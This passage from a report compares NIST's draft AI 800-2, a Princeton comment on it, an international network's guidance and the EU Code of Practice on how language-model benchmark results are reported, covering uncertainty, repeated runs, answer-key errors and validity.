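NIST's own guidance on reporting is the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network's guidance, which members completed in July, still linked to the draft.

The NIST draft covers the random part of the entry well. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft names two sources of variation that add together, the model's random choice of words and the choice of questions. The draft also warns that changes in the prompt's format or the test environment may cause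 random or systematic differences that the statistics do not include. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, and it describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

The draft treats the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted stronger requirements that would make repeated runs a basic part of the method and have evaluators report the variance for each task. They also wanted a warning that one run does not show that a model is reliable.

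The researchers gave another reason to audit the answer key. If a model is confident and right but the key is wrong, the model looks overconfident. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, almost every agent did better on their measures of how well agents predict their own success. They concluded that faulty keys can distort such measures more than they distort the score.

The international network's document is more specific about settings and graders. It recommends that evaluators run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and record the model version, provider, prompts and code version. It also recommends keeping both the model's and the grader's logs, and comparing the grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. For the answer key, it recommends only that evaluators inspect the questions by hand where possible, and does not call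 for them to report an error rate.

It also recommends comparing early results with developers' published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured server, but teams may stop looking for faults once their score matches, which is also a risk when an outside scheme publishes its target. They could reduce this risk by choosing their checks in advance and running them whatever the score.

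According to the network's document, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that follow it to show that their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The requirement is in an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter. In research generally, internal validity means that a result comes from what the researchers meant to test and not from a fault in the method. The network defines external validity to mean that results obtained under test conditions also hold in the real world.

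These three requirements do not match the laboratory's terms one for one. Faulty answer keys, leaked questions and biased graders all threaten internal validity, so an estimate of bias would be evidence for internal validity. The intervals for new questions are relevant to external validity, but they extend the result only to similar questions, not to real work. Reproducibility in the laboratory's sense would require a second team to run the evaluation, because a developer that repeats its own test shows only that the test is repeatable.
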